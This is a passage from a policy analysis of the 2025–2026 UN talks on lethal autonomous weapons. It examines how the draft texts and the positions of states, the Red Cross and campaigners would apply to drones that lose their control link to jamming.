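Another clause requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. That requirement would be hard to meet after a strike, because an army that gets no reports or records back from its drones may never learn that there was an incident to investigate.

### How the qualifiers work

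The December draft says that states "should" ensure deactivation or self-destruction. A drone with no receiver satisfies this clause by carrying a timer, and a drone with neither goes against only a recommendation. The draft doesn't use the phrase "where feasible", although the law of war uses "feasible" for precautions in attack. A rule that an operator must be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible would be stricter about receivers. It would excuse a crew whose signal was jammed, but a drone built without a receiver would break it, because a manufacturer could hardly argue that fitting one was infeasible.

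The list of measures also opens with "inter alia", Latin for "among other things", so a government can argue that it secures human control through a measure not on the list.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft stated only that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law.

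The phrase "context-appropriate" can support opposite conclusions about jamming. A government that wants more freedom can argue that, where links fail, the appropriate control is whatever people can exercise before launch. Its critics can argue that a weapon nobody can correct needs tighter limits than usual, or should not be launched.

Words such as "significant" create a similar difficulty. The draft requires a review of changes that have a significant impact on how a weapon identifies targets. Stop Killer Robots recommended deleting the word to prevent permissive interpretations. For example, if software learns to attack trucks with striped paint, its owner may call that a routine update, though a civilian who drives a striped van would probably consider it significant.

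Word order may matter too. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), delivered on September 1, Bonnie Docherty asked the group to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch, the group's chair, used the same order when he presented the adopted report. These quotations come from automatic transcripts, but if the final text has that order, a lawyer could argue that only the judgment has to be human and that software can supply the control by keeping a jammed drone inside its boundary.

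### What the last week removed

On September 3, In den Bosch dropped a paragraph from the draft. Under its December wording, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to the transcript of the September 3 meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he dropped it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

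He tried to keep the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability by clarifying what they meant in this context, but they were dropped the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and refers only to the law of war instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening provisions that had wide support.

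Removing design and development from the rules matters for lost links because, before a commander sees a weapon, engineers have already decided most of what it does when it loses its link. A commander given a drone without a receiver can only decide whether to launch it. Rules that cover only use leave the responsibility with that commander, even though a cheap part fitted at the factory would have preserved some control.

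The removal of "reliability" matters more for deception. A state that had to show its weapons were adequately reliable would have had to test them against spoofed signals, decoys and paint. The ICRC regards requiring predictability and reliability as a practical way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, so it could argue that the duty still applies without those words. In den Bosch said the final text still depends on people being able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". Those circumstances presumably include jamming, but a state can now dispute what it has to test.

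### Russia, the United States and Türkiye

Diplomats rarely mention jamming by name. Russia, Britain and the United States did not mention it in their first reactions to the revised draft on September 3, and neither did Türkiye in its closing statement. Nor did any delegation that spoke that Thursday morning argue that interference is a reason for tighter control. The chair moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal session that evening, so the public record doesn't show whether anyone raised jamming there.

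The public arguments are about law, military utility and who decides. At the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions. He claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm under the law of war. Since Russia also wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, it could defend a drone without a receiver by saying people chose its route and target types.

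The United States rejected the term "human control" at the March session. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak to protect civilians. The difference matters when a link fails, because an officer can act with care and in good faith entirely before launch, and "good faith" describes the officer's state of mind, not what the weapon does. "Control" at least raises the question of who can limit or stop the weapon afterward. But the draft also counts limits set before launch as measures of control, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

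The United States objected partly because these terms don't come from the existing law of war. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards meet this century's challenges, not whether the words have appeared before. That is a fair point about weapons that fly for hours with nobody able to recall them, since the negotiators of the 1970s had little reason to consider such weapons.

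In addition to its remark about constant control, Türkiye opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument and wants nothing in the report to restrict research or industry. Its large drone industry gives it commercial reasons for both demands, unrelated to jamming.

### The Red Cross and the campaigners

One proposal in the Red Cross's August 2026 working paper addresses the problem of lost links better than any clause the group debated, although the paper does not discuss that problem. The Red Cross wants autonomous weapons restricted to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and may lose that status within minutes. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service.

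An operator with live video may see whether a bus is still carrying soldiers. A drone without a link has only the target description loaded before launch, which the bus matches whether or not soldiers are aboard. Losing the operator matters less if the weapon may attack only tanks, because a tank doesn't become a civilian vehicle when the soldiers get out.

Under the "by nature" restriction, a jammed drone could still attack rocket launchers, but not a civilian pickup that soldiers had borrowed or propane tanks at a gas station, which the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly attacked. Even with the restriction, software may still mistake a tractor for a tank. The December draft limited weapons to "military objects", a looser phrase. The ICRC complained that the later draft had removed the restriction and asked for the "by nature" wording to be restored.

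The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or proximity, or whose target profile represents people. The ten drones near Bakhmut would have violated such a ban if they attacked soldiers as described. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also says armed groups and police forces could acquire them.

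Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots support the same ban on targeting people. In her September statement, Docherty asked the group to keep in its draft the ability to deactivate or neutralize a weapon and the limits on time, space, scale and type of target. But she was willing to leave the ban for later negotiations, and urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one. The campaigners evidently preferred an incomplete text that led to talks to the risk of getting no agreement by insisting on a better one.

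Stop Killer Robots treats users' understanding of a weapon's effects as part of meaningful human control. This understanding matters more as links get worse, because once nobody can intervene, only what the crew understood at launch can guide the strike. The coalition says such understanding depends partly on predictability and reliability, which the final text no longer mentions.

Austria uses the strictest language among the governments. Its delegate said in September that "humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems". Taken literally, "always" would require a drone to stop attacking when its link fails. Austria joined the consensus on a text that doesn't require this, so it either accepts preset limits as a form of control or compromised.

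### The British minister's switch

Britain has been careful in Geneva. On September 3 its delegate asked for a text that was "legally and operationally sound" and praised the revised draft as clearer and more concise. A year earlier, 42 states had declared the draft ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticizes Britain for not joining them. It quotes Prime Minister Keir Starmer, who told the General Assembly in 2024 that militaries were deploying AI "without agreed rules". A month after that speech, a defense minister was asked whether the government supported a treaty and said Britain was working constructively within the group's mandate.

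Al Carns, the armed forces minister, was less careful when he asked for both a human in the loop and the option of removing one "when required", which Carey's Lieber Institute article treats as a contradiction. Under the Geneva text, a weapon's capability determines whether it is autonomous, so one that can operate with or without a human in the loop is autonomous even while a person approves every strike. Britain would therefore have to apply the limits on time, area and targets to it from the start.

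It then matters who or what switches the drone to autonomous mode. A commander might select the mode before launch, for a stretch of road that someone has just checked, or an operator might select it in flight on seeing the signal weaken. Both are human decisions and fit the draft comfortably. The drone might also switch by itself when the link fails, in which case an enemy can remove the human from the loop by jamming the signal. Carns's phrase "when required" covers all three cases.

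### What each position would mean for a drone that loses its link

None of these positions contains a rule written for link loss. The table shows how their general wording would apply to a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target.

| Position | What it would require | May the drone then choose a target? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Limits set before launch; recall, self-destruction or both | Yes, within the limits |
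| Red Cross | The same, with only objects that are military by nature as targets, and never people | Yes, for example a tank or a military radar |
| Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch | Meaningful human control, a way to deactivate the weapon, no attacks on people | Only if limits set before launch and a self-destruct timer count as meaningful control |
| Austria | Humans "always" in control | No, if "always" is literal |
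| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Possibly, if someone uses the option Carns wants |
| United States | Good-faith judgment and care | Yes, if people took care before launch |
| Türkiye | Parameters that a human authorized beforehand | Yes, within those parameters |
| Russia | Whatever form of control the state chooses | Yes, if the state permits it |

Ukraine's ministry rule, which requires a person to confirm the target, is stricter on this point than most of the positions in the table. The American row reflects the delegation's language in March, but the Pentagon's directive is more specific because it limits time and area.

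Most of the positions would allow a drone that has lost its link to attack some targets. They differ mainly on what it may attack and whether anyone must be able to stop it.

### Two more years

The group asked the Review Conference to endorse its text and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. Consensus gives each of the convention's 128 parties a veto. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties in August. Campaigners were gaining support, but a majority has no formal weight under the consensus rule.

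Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria had already warned that another round of deliberation alone would resolve nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain and China asked for a mandate that all or most states could accept, which in practice favors the states least willing to change their positions.

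The conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, and ended early the next morning. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Anews reports that major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, had opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. This fits a Reuters report from March, carried by ThePrint, that names both among the states that consider existing law sufficient.

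Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favor of a treaty during the conference and complained that the organizers had shut civil society and observers out of many discussions. Anews reports that procedural disputes also kept the conference from formally reviewing how states carry out the convention.

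The new mandate is narrow, which could suit governments that want only to restate existing law, but it could still help with lost links. Lawyers disagree over whether the duty to cancel an attack ends when a weapon leaves its crew's reach, and an instrument on applying the law of war is a natural place to settle that. Without requiring a live video link, the experts could also bar weapons from automatically switching to target selection when a link fails, or require a receiver for recall codes wherever fitting one is practicable.

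If the group fails, supporters can turn to the UN General Assembly. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 of the UN's 193 members in favor. The resolution is not binding, but the Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could block a treaty there. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States never ratified it. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had the same gaps, its members would again face the argument from rivals' conduct, because a government that had agreed not to let its jammed drones find and attack targets on their own might be fighting one that had not.
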